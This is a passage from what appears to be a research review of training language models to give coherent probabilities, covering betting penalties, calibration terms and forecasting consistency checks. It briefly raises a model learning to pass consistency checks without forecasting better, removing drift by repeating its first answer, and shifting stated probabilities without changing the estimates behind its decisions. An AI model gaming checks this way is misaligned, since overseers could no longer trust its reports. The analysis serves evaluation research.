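Dragonevskiy credits the calibration term with preventing the collapse. But this experiment also introduced a rule that kept the best version of the model from each run, judged by its accuracy and coherence on separate questions. That rule could have discarded some collapsed versions, so the calibration term may have had a smaller effect than Dragonevskiy suggests.

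In the third experiment, a small neural network learned to divide a betting budget among four genuine bets and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim. Its inputs were the prices and surface features of the wording, with no labels marking the genuine bets. The share of its budget on genuine bets rose from about half to 75 percent, and the model it trained became about as coherent as before. When the same experiment applied the original penalty to the model with 7 billion parameters, one of four runs collapsed. Weakening the betting penalty or strengthening the calibration term prevented this in four later runs.

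A fourth experiment separated the effects of the calibration term and the bettor in the smaller model:

| Training | Median profit on negation | Mean profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Calibration more than halved the profit on negation, but only training with the bettor reduced the profit between formats. This supports Dragonevskiy's claim that training has to compare contexts directly to make a model's answers agree across them. The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, where it halved the profit between formats.

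The original 7-billion-parameter model was nearly certain about almost everything, which helps explain why the median profit against it on the main checks was almost zero, although bets between formats still made money. Dragonevskiy measured this certainty on a scale from 0 for an answer of 0.5 to 1 for complete certainty. Even the model's tenth-percentile scores were 0.70 or more, which corresponds to a probability above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. The model was as certain about invented things as about real ones, while SmolLM3 was much less certain about invented things, as a model with no information about them should be. A bettor can't distinguish coherence that comes with unfounded certainty from coherence that comes with appropriate uncertainty.

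### Training on other targets

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models on only common-sense questions to reduce the drift in repeated answers. The drift also decreased on two other sets of questions, and accuracy stayed about the same as when they asked the models directly.

The fine-tuning had a mixed effect on calibration. On school science questions, the average gap between Llama-3.1-8B's confidence and its accuracy was 0.125 when the model was asked directly. After the fine-tuning, the gap was 0.085 when the prompt included five of the model's earlier answers, but 0.194 when it included only one. A model could also remove the drift by always repeating its first answer.

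Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, didn't train for coherence at all. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles, mostly asking for the name of a person or place, and rewarded it for correct answers and for well-judged confidence. They then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten checks on questions about events up to 2028. The bettor's average profit fell from 0.031 to 0.026, or about 15 percent. (Their main text says 44 percent, which doesn't match their detailed results.)

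The profit fell on nine of the ten checks but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 on negation, the simplest of them. This may be because most training questions asked for a single best answer and its probability, so the model rarely had to judge whether a stated event would happen.

In theory, perfect training on outcomes would make a model coherent, because for any incoherent set of answers there is a coherent set with a lower error in every state. But this training gives very little reward for removing a small contradiction, while a betting penalty is much more sensitive to one. If the model's probabilities for an event and its complement add up to 1.02, a bettor makes 0.01 per unit of stake, but correcting the answers improves the Brier score by only 0.0001.

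### Do coherence and accuracy go together?

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the bettor's overall profit correlated with forecasting error at 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. But the error rate on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with forecasting error almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38, so more capable models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate.

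Experiments that change coherence directly also give little evidence that training for coherence improves accuracy. Correcting GPT-4o-mini's contradictions didn't reliably improve its forecasts, and Yuan and colleagues' model was just as accurate without the penalty for inconsistency. In Dragonevskiy's second experiment, the profit on negation fell almost two-hundredfold, while accuracy rose by less than the typical variation between runs. Training for accuracy does seem to help coherence somewhat.

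The correlation could also disappear once developers train on the measure. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on consistency checks without forecasting any better. A low profit is therefore better evidence of accuracy if developers haven't trained the model to achieve it.

### Does coherence carry over to new bets and contexts?

Dragonevskiy predicted that training against bets on two claims would make a model coherent on new examples of the same patterns, but not on patterns with three claims. The results for three claims were mixed. In the first experiment, the profit on conjunctions (A, B, and "A and B") was the same as before training. But in the second, the profit on transitivity fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015. Transitivity means, for example, that if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third.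 The profit was small to begin with, and the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, so this is weak evidence that the model would be coherent on ordinary text.

The evidence on contexts is even more limited. Dragonevskiy trained and tested on the same two formats, so we don't know whether the model would give the same probabilities in a third. The common-prior test requires bets across contexts with different evidence, and none of these experiments trained a model against such bets. In the nearest results, from Chandak and colleagues, the profit on the three checks that involve conditional probabilities fell by 15, 3 and 18 percent. Andrews also cites Qiu and colleagues, who taught language models to imitate a Bayesian model's updates and found improvements on new tasks too.

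### Working out consistent answers

A model might pass a betting test by calculating consistent answers when asked, without storing a prior anywhere. If it always reaches the same probabilities for the basic outcomes from the same evidence, and derives its other probabilities from them, then those basic probabilities are a prior in the sense that matters here, even if the model calculates them on demand.

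A model's answers can conflict across sessions if its calculation begins differently in each one. Suppose the model first divides a stock's return into four ranges, from a large fall to a large rise. In one session it gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, and in another 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15. Answers derived within either session are coherent. But if the model is asked only about a large fall in the first session, it answers 0.10, and if it is asked only about the complement in the second, it answers 0.85. A bettor can buy both claims for 0.95 and collect 1. Training the model to reason its way to consistent answers within a session would not remove this contradiction.

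A model could also learn a rule that it applies only to familiar wording. Dragonevskiy checked for this by replacing the Russian for "it is not the case that", which appeared in training, with the Russian for "it is false that". Against the trained Phi model, the median profit was practically zero with the familiar phrase and 0.005 with the new one, compared with 0.126 for a control model. Most, but not all, of the coherence therefore carried over to the new phrase.

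Finally, a penalty on a model's stated probabilities might change them without changing the estimates behind its decisions. None of these studies compared a model's decisions with its stated probabilities after training.
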